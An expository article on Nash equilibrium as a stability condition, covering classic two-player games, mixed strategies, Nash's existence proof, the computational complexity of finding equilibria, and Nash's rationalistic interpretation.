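# Nash Equilibrium as a Stability Condition

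## Games, strategies and payoffs

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several parties each make a choice and each party's result depends on everyone's choices. Examples include two firms setting their prices and two drivers meeting on a narrow road. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices, one for each party, from which nobody gains by changing their own choice alone. It is named after the American mathematician John Nash, who defined it in 1950, and is now the most widely used solution concept for games in which the parties cannot bind one another by contract.

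Textbooks often describe a Nash equilibrium as stable. How well the word fits depends on whether the disturbance is one player changing strategy alone, several players changing together, or a player making a mistake. Four simple games can introduce the few terms needed to distinguish these cases.

### Players, plans and what the numbers mean

Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defined a finite game by a set of players, a finite set of pure strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of pure strategies. A pure strategy is a definite course of action, which in a game with several moves means a plan covering every situation in which the player might have to act. Nash's worked example was a three-player poker game in which each hand is one card, high or low. A pure strategy in that game is a full plan such as "bet on a high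 card, pass on a low one, and fold if anyone then bets," rather than a single action such as "bet."

A strategy profile is a list with one strategy for each player. The profile is usually written s, with s_i for player i's strategy and s_-i for everyone else's strategies, so u_i(s_i, s_-i) is player i's payoff when i plays s_i and the others play s_-i. This split is useful because nearly everything that follows depends on changing s_i while holding s_-i fixed.

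Payoffs are utilities, which are numbers that represent a player's preferences over the possible results. They already include everything the player cares about, including pride, fairness and sympathy for the opponent. They also reflect the player's attitude to risk. If a player's preferences among gambles meet the consistency conditions of the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, utilities can be assigned so that the player always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, as with temperature, so multiplying all of one player's payoffs by ten does not change the preferences they represent, and a 9 for one player is not comparable with a 9 for another.

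Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, shows how reading payoffs as money leads to mistakes. In his example, a proposer offers a responder either half of a sum or a tenth of it. The responder must take the half but may refuse the tenth, in which case both get nothing. If both cared only about money, the responder would accept the tenth, and the proposer, foreseeing this, would offer it. In laboratory bargaining of this kind, many responders refuse small shares and many proposers offer large ones. Weibull argues that such results do not refute game theory, as experimenters first thought. A responder who would rather have nothing than accept a tenth is acting on her preferences, and a proposer who offers her half is doing what the theory predicts for the game they are playing. The encounter can end in three ways, so each person has six possible strict rankings of the outcomes, and the same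 rules allow 36 possible games.

Under this defence, anyone who may revise the payoffs after seeing the behaviour can fit almost any behaviour, and the theory then predicts nothing. Weibull argues that experimenters should therefore find out their subjects' preferences as well as fix the rules and the money. In a game on paper, the payoffs are given, and they already include any guilt that one of the players below would feel about a choice. A player with stronger feelings would have different payoffs and so would be in a different game.

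### Four games

In each table, one player picks a row and the other picks a column at the same time. The first number in a cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's. All four games are symmetric, meaning that the players have the same strategies and the same payoff function u(x, y), which gives the payoff of playing x against someone who plays y. A best reply is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against given strategies of the others.

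In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each a lighter sentence for testifying against the other. Each suspect can cooperate by staying silent or defect by testifying.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other suspect cooperates, defecting yields 3 and cooperating yields 2. If the other suspect defects, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Defecting is therefore the best reply whatever the other suspect does, and in Nash's terms it dominates cooperating. If both suspects follow this reasoning, each gets 1, although each would get 2 if both cooperated.

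In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either of them can catch a hare alone.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Hare | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

These payoffs come from the game theorist Robert Aumann, who used them in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990); Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, reprints the table and treats it as a variant of the Stag Hunt. The best reply to stag is stag, which yields 9 rather than 8, and the best reply to hare is hare, which yields 7 rather than 0. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *The Stag Hunt*, contrasts the Prisoner's Dilemma, where individual rationality conflicts with mutual benefit, with the Stag Hunt, where the rational choice depends on what a hunter believes the other will do. With Aumann's payoffs, a hare hunter also does slightly better when the other hunter goes after the stag,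 getting 8 instead of 7.

In Hawk–Dove, two animals compete for a prize worth 2. Each either fights for it (hawk) or displays and backs off if attacked (dove). An injury lowers an animal's payoff by 4.

| | Hawk | Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1, −1 | 2, 0 |
| Dove | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Two hawks fight until one of them is hurt. Each has an even chance of winning the prize, worth 2, or losing 4, for an average of −1. Two doves don't fight, and each gets the prize half the time, for an average of 1. The best reply is to do the opposite of the other player. Against a hawk, backing off yields 0 and fighting yields −1, while against a dove, fighting yields 2 and displaying yields 1. Biologists use the game to study how animals come to behave as they do, and in their version the strategies are inherited habits rather than choices.

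Rock–Paper–Scissors is the children's game in which rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Paper | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Scissors | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

The best replies form a cycle. Paper is the best reply to rock, scissors to paper, and rock to scissors. Whatever pair of pure strategies the two children choose, at least one of them would have done better by playing something else.

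### Mixed strategies

A child who plays well at Rock–Paper–Scissors tries to be unpredictable. Game theory makes this precise with the mixed strategy, a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies. "Rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each" is a mixed strategy, and "rock for certain" is one too, of an extreme kind. When players mix, the payoff to each is an expected payoff, the average over all the combinations that might come up, with each combination weighted by its probability. For two players in a symmetric game, where x_i is the probability that the first player puts on pure strategy i and y_j the probability that the second puts on j,

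u(x, y) = Σ_i Σ_j x_i y_j u(i, j).

A mixed strategy's expected payoff is the weighted average of the payoffs of the pure strategies in it. It can never exceed the best of those payoffs, and a mixture is a best reply only if every pure strategy in it is a best reply. In Hawk–Dove, against an opponent who plays hawk half the time, the expected payoff is ½(−1) + ½(2) = ½ for hawk and ½(0) + ½(1) = ½ for dove, so every mixture of the two also has an expected payoff of ½. In rock-paper-scissors, against a child who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, the expected payoff is ¼ for paper, 0 for rock and −¼ for scissors. Paper is the only best reply, and mixing in either of the others lowers the expected payoff.

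The Stag Hunt shows why a player who is unsure of the others needs to know how much better one result is than another, as well as which is better. Let p be the probability that the other hunter goes for the stag. With Aumann's payoffs, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 9p, and hunting hare has an expected payoff of 8p + 7(1 − p), or 7 + p. Stag is the better choice only when p is above 7/8. Charness ran this game with money, at ten times Aumann's numbers, and the threshold is still 7/8 because only the unit changed. In another version, he paid a player who hunted stag alone 50 instead of 0 and left the other amounts unchanged. This keeps the four possible payoffs in the same order but lowers the threshold to 2/3.

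Nash's small three-player poker game illustrates mixed strategies. In his solution, the third player bluffs with probability 0.635 when holding a low card after the other two have passed. The second player, with another player still to act, bluffs on a low card with probability only 0.044. The first player often holds back with a high card, opening on it less than a third of the time.

### From Cournot to Nash

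The idea of mutual best replies is more than a century older than Nash's paper. In 1838 the French mathematician and economist Antoine Augustin Cournot imagined two proprietors, each with a spring of mineral water that costs nothing to run. Each decides how much to sell, and the price falls as the total rises. Streb (2015), in *Nash's interpretations of equilibrium*, works through the case with a straight-line demand curve. For example, suppose the price is 12 minus the total quantity. A proprietor whose rival sells q then earns most by selling (12 − q)/2. Both proprietors satisfy this rule only when each sells 4, so the price is 4 and each earns 16.

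Cournot compared this with what a monopolist would do. A single owner would sell 6, so two proprietors acting together could each sell 3 at a price of 6 and earn 18. But the best reply to a rival who sells 3 is to sell 4.5, which earns 20.25. The conflict is much the same as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, except that each proprietor chooses from a continuous range of quantities rather than between two options.

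Cournot also described how the proprietors might arrive at their quantities, each replying in turn to the other's last choice. Starting from a lone seller's 6, the replies are 3, 4.5, 3.75, 4.125 and so on, approaching 4. Economists argued over this process for decades because each proprietor keeps treating the rival's quantity as fixed while watching it change, and so, according to Streb, ignores information that a rational person would use. The critics objected mostly to this process rather than to the pair of quantities it leads to.

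Von Neumann approached the problem through parlour games. In 1928 he solved the two-person zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Giocoli (2004) explains in *Nash Equilibrium* that von Neumann's rational player considers the worst outcome of each strategy and picks the strategy whose worst outcome is least bad. In Rock–Paper–Scissors, that means playing each move with probability one third, which guarantees an expected payoff of 0 against any opponent. The method's main attraction is that the player need not guess what the opponent will do.

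The cautious choice is less attractive outside zero-sum games. In the Stag Hunt it is the hare, which guarantees at least 7, but a hunter who always plays it safe will choose the hare even when his partner is certain to hunt the stag, and will get 8 instead of 9. Von Neumann and Morgenstern knew their method had this limit. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), they dealt with larger games by supposing that the players form coalitions, which reduced every such game to a zero-sum contest between two camps. This approach required something to hold the coalitions together.

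*Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash 1950) dropped coalitions and proved in a single page that every finite game, whatever its number of players or payoffs, has at least one profile, possibly mixed, in which each strategy is a best reply to the rest. In two-person zero-sum games, these profiles are exactly the pairs of von Neumann's "good" strategies. Martin Shubik, a fellow student of Nash's at Princeton, recalled in 1991 that he had taken one look at the idea and told Nash that it was Cournot's. Streb agrees that the concept is the same, but notes that Cournot had only a single application, whereas Nash defined it generally.

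Nash called a game cooperative if the players can talk and form coalitions "which will be enforced by an umpire". He called his own games non-cooperative because they have no umpire. The term does not imply hostility, since players in a non-cooperative game may want the same thing, as the two stag hunters do. The hunters may agree the night before to go after the stag, but in the morning each will keep to the agreement only if that is the better choice.

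## The deviation inequality

On the morning of the hunt, each hunter compares two payoffs: what he gets by going after the stag as agreed, and what he would get by chasing a hare while the other keeps the agreement. A Nash equilibrium is a profile at which this comparison gives no player a reason to change. If s* is the profile, the condition is

u_i(s*_i, s*_-i) ≥ u_i(s_i, s*_-i) for every player i and every alternative s_i.

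The left side is player i's payoff when everyone plays s*. The right side is i's payoff from a unilateral deviation, in which i plays s_i while the others keep playing their strategies in s*. The right side minus the left is the deviation gain from s_i, and at a Nash equilibrium no deviation gain is positive.

The others' strategies, s*_-i, are the same on both sides of the inequality, so it compares two situations that differ only in one player's choice. Nobody else changes strategy, either at the same time or in reaction. A player in a real conflict may well expect a reaction, but then the game has several moves, and the others' strategies are plans that already include their responses.

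The inequality must hold for every player and every strategy available to that player, so a single profitable deviation by one player disqualifies the profile. The sign is ≥ rather than >, so a profile can be an equilibrium even if some player would do equally well with another strategy and therefore has no payoff reason to stay.

In Nash's 1950 paper, one profile "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first is a best reply to the other players' strategies in the second. In the Stag Hunt, (hare, stag) counters (stag, hare), because the row player's best reply to hare is hare and the column player's best reply to stag is stag. The profile (stag, stag) counters itself. Nash defined an equilibrium point as a "self-countering n-tuple", where an n-tuple is a list of n strategies, one for each player.

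In the 1951 paper, Nash instead used an equation, in which each player's payoff at an equilibrium point equals the maximum the player could get while the others' strategies stay fixed. This is equivalent to the inequality. A player's present strategy is one of those available, so the maximum can never be lower than the present payoff, and the two are equal exactly when no alternative is better.

### Pure deviations and the indifference rule

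A mixed strategy never yields more than the best pure strategy in it, so if no pure strategy would raise a player's payoff, no mixed strategy would either. This means that only pure strategies need to be checked, although even a player with two of them has infinitely many mixed strategies. Testing a profile in a game with ten players and five pure strategies each requires computing only fifty payoffs and comparing each with what the player already gets.

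Averaging also restricts what a player can mix in equilibrium. Suppose player i's strategy puts probability c_a on each pure strategy a, and let p_a be the payoff that a would yield against the others' strategies. Player i's payoff is then Σ_a c_a p_a, which in equilibrium must equal M, the highest of the p_a. Since no p_a is above M, the average would be below M if any strategy with positive probability yielded less than M. Every pure strategy that a player uses with positive probability in equilibrium must therefore be a best reply, so all of them yield the same payoff.

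Nash showed that this rule is sufficient as well as necessary, so a profile is an equilibrium if every pure strategy in use is a best reply. Game theorists often call it the indifference rule, because a player who mixes must be indifferent among the strategies in the mixture. People usually find mixed equilibria by hand with this rule, looking for probabilities for one player that make the other indifferent.

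### Testing the games

Each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt has only one pure alternative, so each cell needs two comparisons.

| Profile (row, column) | Row player's gain from switching | Column player's gain from switching | Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, Cooperate | 1 | 1 | No |
| Cooperate, Defect | 1 | −1 | No |
| Defect, Cooperate | −1 | 1 | No |
| Defect, Defect | −1 | −1 | Yes |
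| Stag, Stag | −1 | −1 | Yes |
| Stag, Hare | 7 | 1 | No |
| Hare, Stag | 1 | 7 | No |
| Hare, Hare | −7 | −7 | Yes |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only mutual defection satisfies the inequality. Each suspect would gain 1 if both switched to cooperation but would lose 1 by switching alone, and the inequality applies only to changes by one player. Example 2 in the 1951 paper has the same structure. Both players get −1 at its only equilibrium, although another cell would give each of them 1.

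The Stag Hunt has two pure equilibria, and both hunters are worse off at the hare equilibrium. A single hunter who leaves the hare equilibrium loses 7, while one who leaves the stag equilibrium loses only 1. Gains computed one player at a time may not hold if both players switch at once. From (stag, hare), the stag hunter would gain 7 by switching alone, and the hare hunter would gain 1. If both switch, they arrive at (hare, stag), and the original stag hunter gains 8 while the original hare hunter loses 8.

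The Stag Hunt has a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies. A hunter is indifferent between stag and hare when the other goes for the stag with probability 7/8, so if both hunt the stag with that probability, neither can gain by changing strategy. Each then has an expected payoff of 63/8, or 7.875.

In Hawk–Dove, the two profiles with one hawk and one dove are equilibria. The hawk would get 1 instead of 2 by switching to dove, and the dove would get −1 instead of 0 by switching to hawk. Two hawks or two doves are not an equilibrium, since either animal would gain 1 by switching. For the mixed equilibrium, let h be the probability that the other animal plays hawk. Playing hawk then yields −h + 2(1 − h), or 2 − 3h, and playing dove yields 1 − h. These are equal when h = ½, so in the mixed equilibrium each animal plays hawk half the time and has an expected payoff of ½.

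An animal in this equilibrium would also expect a payoff of ½ if it always fought or never did, so it does no better by fighting exactly half the time. The equilibrium probability is one half because that makes the opponent indifferent between fighting and not fighting.

The two players' probabilities can differ. Example 5 in Nash's 1951 paper is a game in which the players want to coordinate but prefer different ways of doing so. The row player chooses between a and b, and the column player between α and β.

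| | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 2 | −1, −4 |
| b | −4, −1 | 2, 1 |

Both (a, α) and (b, β) are equilibria. From (a, α), the row player would lose 5 by switching and the column player would lose 6. From (b, β), the losses would be 3 and 2.

For the mixed equilibrium, let p be the probability that the row player chooses a, and q the probability that the column player chooses α. The column player expects 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 from α and −4p + (1 − p) = 1 − 5p from β, which are equal when p = 1/4. The row player expects q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 from a and −4q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − 6q from b, which are equal when q = 3/8. The mixed equilibrium is therefore p = 1/4 and q = 3/8, with each player's probability determined by the other player's payoffs.

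Both players have an expected payoff of −1/4 in this equilibrium, less than each would get in either pure equilibrium. They fail to coordinate with probability 7/16. The row player could also guarantee an expected payoff of −1/4 against any opponent by choosing a with probability 3/4, the cautious strategy von Neumann would have recommended.

Nash added that "empirical tests show a tendency toward (a, α)", without describing the tests. The thresholds suggest one reason for this tendency. The row player does better with a whenever the chance of α is above 3/8, and the column player does better with α whenever the chance of a is above 1/4. Players who have no idea what to expect, and so treat the other's two strategies as equally likely, would play (a, α).

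Example 5 also shows that equilibrium is a property of a whole profile. The strategy a belongs to one pure equilibrium and β to another, but a played against β is not an equilibrium and gives the players −1 and −4. In a two-person zero-sum game, any equilibrium strategy of one player is in equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other. Nash called games with this property solvable and listed Example 5 as unsolvable.

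### Strict, weak and approximate equilibria

An equilibrium is strict if every unilateral deviation lowers the deviator's payoff, and weak if some unilateral deviation leaves it unchanged. All the pure equilibria found so far are strict, so a small change in the payoffs or in the other players' probabilities would not make deviating worthwhile.

Any equilibrium in which a player mixes between two or more pure strategies is weak. By the indifference rule, each pure strategy in the mixture yields the player's equilibrium payoff, so the player could play any one of them with certainty and lose nothing. *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) equivalently defines a strict equilibrium as one that is the unique best reply to itself, so every strict equilibrium is in pure strategies. Rock–Paper–Scissors has no strict equilibrium, since in its only equilibrium both players play each move with probability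 one third.

A pure equilibrium can be weak too. In Example 4 of Nash's 1951 paper, each player's payoff depends only on the other's choice. The row player gets 1 if the column player chooses α and 0 if he chooses β, and the column player gets 1 if the row player chooses a and 0 if she chooses b. Neither can change their own payoff, so every deviation gain is zero and every profile is an equilibrium. This includes (b, β), where both get 0, although each could give the other 1 without lowering their own payoff. Nash used Example 6, another game with a weak pure equilibrium, to illustrate "instability".

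Between strict and weak equilibria are those Van Damme calls quasi-strict, in which every player uses all of their pure best replies with positive probability. The mixed equilibrium of Hawk–Dove is quasi-strict. The animals are indifferent between hawk and dove, but they already use both, so no unused strategy would do as well. Henk Norde proved in 1999 that every two-player game has a quasi-strict equilibrium, but some three-player games have none.

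Strict equilibria are common, but many games have none. By Melvin Dresher's calculation, which van Damme cites, about 63% of large games (a share of 1 − 1/e) have at least one pure equilibrium if their payoffs are random. Van Damme also reports that a typical game with k ≥ 1 pure equilibria has at least 2k − 1 equilibria in all. The Stag Hunt, Hawk–Dove and Example 5 each have this minimum number, with two pure equilibria and one mixed.

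The largest gain that any player can get from a pure deviation measures how far a profile s is from satisfying the inequality. Player i's gain from deviating to a pure strategy a is u_i(a, s_-i) − u_i(s). If the largest gain is at most ε, the profile is an ε-equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0. For example, if both animals in Hawk–Dove fight with probability 0.6, hawk yields 0.2, dove yields 0.4, and the mixture yields 0.28. The best deviation is to dove, with a gain of 0.12, so the profile is a 0.12-equilibrium.

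A small ε can be a reasonable allowance for people who don't bother to change for a tiny improvement, but behaviour in an ε-equilibrium can be very different from behaviour in any exact one. Suppose two players play the Prisoner's Dilemma 100 times, with each player's payoff averaged over the rounds, and both use tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other's previous move. They cooperate throughout and average 2. The best deviation is to defect in the last round, when the other can no longer respond, and this raises the average by 0.01. The pair of strategies is therefore a 0.01-equilibrium in which both players always cooperate, while in every exact Nash equilibrium both defect in all 100 rounds.

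### Why every finite game has an equilibrium

Nash's 1951 proof of existence uses deviation gains directly. He defined a rule that takes any profile and produces a new one by moving each player's probabilities towards pure strategies that would have done better. For player i and pure strategy a, let φ_ia be the gain from deviating to a if that gain is positive, and zero otherwise. If a had probability c_a, its new probability is

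c′_a = (c_a + φ_ia) / (1 + Σ_b φ_ib).

The numerator gives extra weight to each strategy with a positive deviation gain, and the denominator rescales the weights so they again add up to one. In the Hawk–Dove profile where both animals fight with probability 0.6, dove has a deviation gain of 0.12 and hawk has none. The new probability of hawk is 0.6/1.12, or about 0.536.

A fixed point of the rule is a profile that the rule leaves unchanged. Every Nash equilibrium is a fixed point because no deviation gain is positive at an equilibrium, so every φ is zero and the profile stays the same.

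Conversely, suppose the rule leaves a profile unchanged, and consider any player i. Among the pure strategies that i uses, the one with the lowest payoff cannot yield more than i's average. Its φ is therefore zero, and its new probability is its old probability divided by 1 + Σ_b φ_ib. Since the profile is unchanged, the divisor must be 1, so every φ of player i is zero. No player therefore has a profitable pure deviation, so the fixed points are exactly the equilibria.

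Finally, Nash used a theorem of L. E. J. Brouwer to show that the rule has a fixed point. By this theorem, any continuous map from a solid ball to itself has at least one fixed point. The same is true of any shape that can be continuously deformed into a ball, and the set of all mixed-strategy profiles of a finite game is such a shape. The rule is continuous because a small change in the probabilities makes only a small change in the payoffs, and so in the φ's, and the denominator is never less than 1.

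The theorem is easy to see when there is only one probability to consider. Suppose both animals in Hawk–Dove use the same h. The rule moves h = 0 up to ½ and h = 1 down to ½. A graph of the new probability against the old one therefore starts above the diagonal and ends below it, and since it has no jumps, it must cross the diagonal. It crosses at h = ½, which the rule leaves unchanged. Brouwer's theorem guarantees such a fixed point for any number of players and strategies.

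Mixed strategies are essential here because pure profiles are isolated points, and in Rock–Paper–Scissors none of the nine is an equilibrium. Continuity matters as well, which is why Nash did not simply send each profile to the best replies against it. In Hawk–Dove the best reply jumps from hawk to dove as h passes ½, and at ½ every mixture is a best reply. His 1950 proof handled this with a theorem of Shizuo Kakutani, which David Gale had suggested to him. The theorem allows a map to send a point to a set of points, provided that each set is convex (it contains every mixture of its members) and that the map has a closed graph, a condition that takes the place of continuity. Best replies meet both requirements. The 1951 rule avoids sets because it shifts probability gradually.

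The theorem also requires limits on the strategies. If two players each name a whole number and the higher number wins, there is no equilibrium, because whoever is not winning can always name a higher one. Van Damme notes that the theorem extends to games with continuous ranges of strategies if the ranges are closed and bounded and the payoffs are continuous. This extension covers Cournot's proprietors if each can sell any quantity from 0 to 12.

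The 1951 paper also proves that every finite symmetric game has an equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy. If all players start with the same strategy, Nash's rule changes their strategies in the same way, so they still match afterwards. The proof can therefore apply Brouwer's theorem to these profiles alone. In Hawk–Dove the symmetric equilibrium is the mixed one, since the animals behave differently in the two pure equilibria.

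The existence of an equilibrium does not imply that play near it moves towards it, even under the rule in Nash's proof. Suppose both hunters in the Stag Hunt go for the stag with probability 0.8, slightly less than the 7/8 of the mixed equilibrium. Hare then has a deviation gain of 0.48, and the rule reduces the probability of stag to about 0.54. A second application reduces it to about 0.22. The mixed equilibrium is a fixed point of the rule, but profiles that start near it can move away. Nash's proof does not need the rule to converge and is not a model of how people play.

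Some games have a simpler existence proof, which also gives a pure equilibrium. Van Damme describes potential games, in which a single function P of the profile rises or falls by exactly as much as the payoff of any player who deviates alone. The Stag Hunt is one, with P equal to 1 at (stag, stag), 7 at (hare, hare) and 0 at the other two profiles. A finite game has finitely many pure profiles, so P reaches its maximum at one of them. No player can gain by deviating alone from that profile, since the gain would raise P above its maximum.

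### Checking a profile and finding one

Checking whether a profile is an equilibrium takes little computation. For each player, a computer calculates the payoff of every pure strategy against the others' strategies and checks whether any exceeds the player's current payoff. The running time grows roughly in proportion to the size of the payoff table.

Finding an equilibrium can be much harder. With two players, one method is to guess which pure strategies each player uses and then solve equations like those for Example 5. If each player has 20 strategies, there are about a trillion pairs of guesses, and one more strategy per player multiplies that number by four. With three players the equations are harder because they multiply two opponents' probabilities together, and the solutions may be irrational. In the poker game of the 1951 paper, the first player opens on a high card with probability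 (21 − √321)/10, or about 0.308.

Better methods exist, and some solve two-person zero-sum games in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the game. Computer scientists know of no polynomial-time method for all games, and they have good evidence that none exists.

The evidence starts from a problem called End-of-Line, which concerns an enormous collection of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. A short program computes the neighbours of any point. One point has an arrow out but none in, so it starts a line. The line must end somewhere, and the task is to find an end. Following the arrows works, but the line may have exponentially many points. *On Existence and Computational Complexity of Quasi-strict Equilibria* (2026) defines the class PPAD as the problems that can be translated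 into End-of-Line. A problem is PPAD-complete if it is in the class and End-of-Line can also be translated into it, which makes it as hard as any other problem in the class.

Finding Nash equilibria is PPAD-complete. According to *Pure-Circuit* (2022), Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou established this for ε-equilibria with an exponentially small ε, and Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng extended it to a much larger ε that shrinks only polynomially as the game grows. Chen, Deng and Teng's result holds even for two players. According to *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026), finding exact equilibria of three-player games is complete for another class, FIXP, which covers exact fixed points, including irrational ones, of maps like the one in Nash's proof.

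None of this proves outright that finding an equilibrium is hard. A proposed equilibrium is easy to check, so if P = NP (every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve), there is a fast way to find one. Proving that no fast method exists would therefore also settle P versus NP, which was still open in December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

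The strongest indirect evidence that no fast method can find equilibria in all games comes from cryptography. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) lists several proofs that PPAD contains hard problems if certain cryptographic problems are hard. A 2022 proof assumes that it is hard to solve systems of linear equations with small errors added, and hard to square a number repeatedly faster than one step at a time. A 2026 proof assumes that it is hard to find short whole-number solutions to linear equations. A fast method for finding equilibria in all games would break these assumptions.

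Batziou and colleagues' own result concerns supermodular games, which always have pure equilibria. In these games, a higher choice by one player makes higher choices more attractive to the others, much as one hunter's choice of stag makes stag more attractive to the other. Finding a pure equilibrium in these games is equivalent to finding a fixed point of an order-preserving map. They prove that no polynomial-time method can do this in general if any of several cryptographic assumptions holds.

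Accepting a larger ε helps only up to a point. Computer scientists usually rescale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, so that every profile is a 1-equilibrium. For two players, there is a simple method that always finds a ½-equilibrium:

1. Choose any row.
2. Find the column player's best reply to it.
3. Find the row player's best reply to that column.
4. Let the row player play the two rows with probability one half each, and let the column player keep to the column.

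The row player already uses a best reply half the time, so they can gain at most ½ by deviating. The column player's choice is a best reply to one of the two rows, so they can also gain at most ½. In Rock–Paper–Scissors, if the method starts from rock, the row player mixes rock and scissors equally while the column player always plays paper. The row player could gain 1 by always playing scissors, which is exactly ½ when payoffs are rescaled from [−1, 1] to [0, 1].

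More elaborate methods had brought the guarantee down to 0.3393 and, fifteen years later, to 1/3. Li and Li's *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2026) lowered it to about 0.3095, with an algorithm and a proof that OpenAI's Codex developed. A method by Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta achieves a guarantee of ε for any fixed ε, however small, in quasi-polynomial time. It takes roughly n^(log n) steps for a game with n strategies per player, which is slower than polynomial time but much faster than exponential.

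Quasi-polynomial time is probably close to the best possible for finding approximate equilibria. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that for some constant ε, finding an ε-equilibrium of a two-player game requires quasi-polynomial time if End-of-Line requires exponential time. Under the same assumption, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, showed that for every ε below 1, the problem requires quasi-polynomial time with some fixed number of players. This includes ε = 0.99, which lets a player forgo nearly the whole range of payoffs.

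In 2026, preprints by OpenAI and by Anthropic's Claude reported refutations of the exponential-time hypothesis for logical satisfiability problems, using algorithms slightly faster than it allows. Deng and colleagues explain that the saving is too small to contradict the less well-known version for PPAD, the assumption about End-of-Line, which already permits savings of that size. In the same year, an internal OpenAI model proved a conjecture from *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein, 2015). It follows that in large games it is PPAD-hard even to find a profile at which all but a small fraction of the players have little to gain by deviating. The proof is listed in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026).

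These results limit what any process of play can achieve. If some simple routine of trial and adjustment quickly led players to an approximate equilibrium in every game, with ε as small as desired, a programmer could solve a PPAD-complete problem quickly by simulating the players. If the cryptographic assumptions are right, no such routine exists, although some routines may still work quickly for particular kinds of game.

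## Equilibrium as a self-enforcing prediction

If no quick routine of trial and adjustment leads to an equilibrium in every game, there must be some other reason to expect players to reach one. Nash gave two reasons in his 27-page doctoral thesis, which Princeton accepted in May 1950. According to *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), both appear in the thesis's last pages and in none of his other publications. One is the mass-action interpretation, in which members of large populations play the game repeatedly and learn from experience. The other, which became the standard one, concerns rational players who meet once, know the whole game and have only reasoning to guide them. Nash called this second interpretation "quite strongly a rationalistic and idealizing interpretation".

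### Nash's argument

Nash asked what a rational prediction of the players' behaviour would have to be like, and he set three requirements:

1. The prediction is unique.
2. The players can deduce it and make use of it.
3. Knowing what to expect of the others gives no player a reason to depart from it.

Suppose the prediction is a profile s*. Every player can deduce it, so player i expects the others to play s*_-i and, being rational, chooses a best reply to s*_-i. If s*_i were not a best reply, player i would gain by playing something else, so knowing the prediction would lead i to depart from it. Therefore s*_i must be a best reply to s*_-i for every player i, which is the deviation inequality.

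A prediction or agreement is self-enforcing if everyone has reason to follow it when they expect the others to follow it. Suppose an economist predicts that each of Cournot's two proprietors will sell 3, the quantity that maximises their joint earnings. A proprietor who believes the prediction will sell 4.5, so if both believe it, it will be wrong. If the economist instead predicts that each will sell 4, a proprietor who believes the prediction will sell 4.

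Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already reasoned indirectly in this way about two-person zero-sum games. They assumed that a satisfactory theory of rational play existed and worked out what it would have to be. As van Damme puts it, such a theory must not be self-defeating. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa restated the argument in their textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957). If a theory of non-cooperative games singles out one strategy for each player, and knowing the theory leads no one to choose differently, then the strategies must form an equilibrium. Nash had required a rational prediction to be unique, whereas Luce and Raiffa treated uniqueness as a condition of the argument.

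The argument shows only that if a theory names one profile and everyone believes it, that profile satisfies the deviation inequality. It does not show that such a theory exists, or that people believe any theory about the game they are playing. It also requires that players can deduce the prediction, which is demanding in a large game because they may be unable to compute an equilibrium. Someone else could compute one and announce it, since a proposed equilibrium is easy to check, but the players would then be relying on the announcement as well as their own reasoning.

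Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, points out that the argument supports the claim that if a game has a unique rational solution, that solution is a Nash equilibrium. To conclude that a game's unique Nash equilibrium is its rational solution, we need the further premise that the game has a rational solution. Sugden's example is a version of Matching Pennies, in which one player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ.

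| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability 1/3, but no belief makes this the row player's only rational choice. If he thinks the column player will show heads with probability above 1/3, he should show heads for certain, and if he thinks the probability is below 1/3, he should show tails. If he thinks it is exactly 1/3, every strategy gives him the same expected payoff. Nash's third requirement holds here because the row player has no reason to depart from the prediction, but he also has no reason to conform to it, as in every weak equilibrium.

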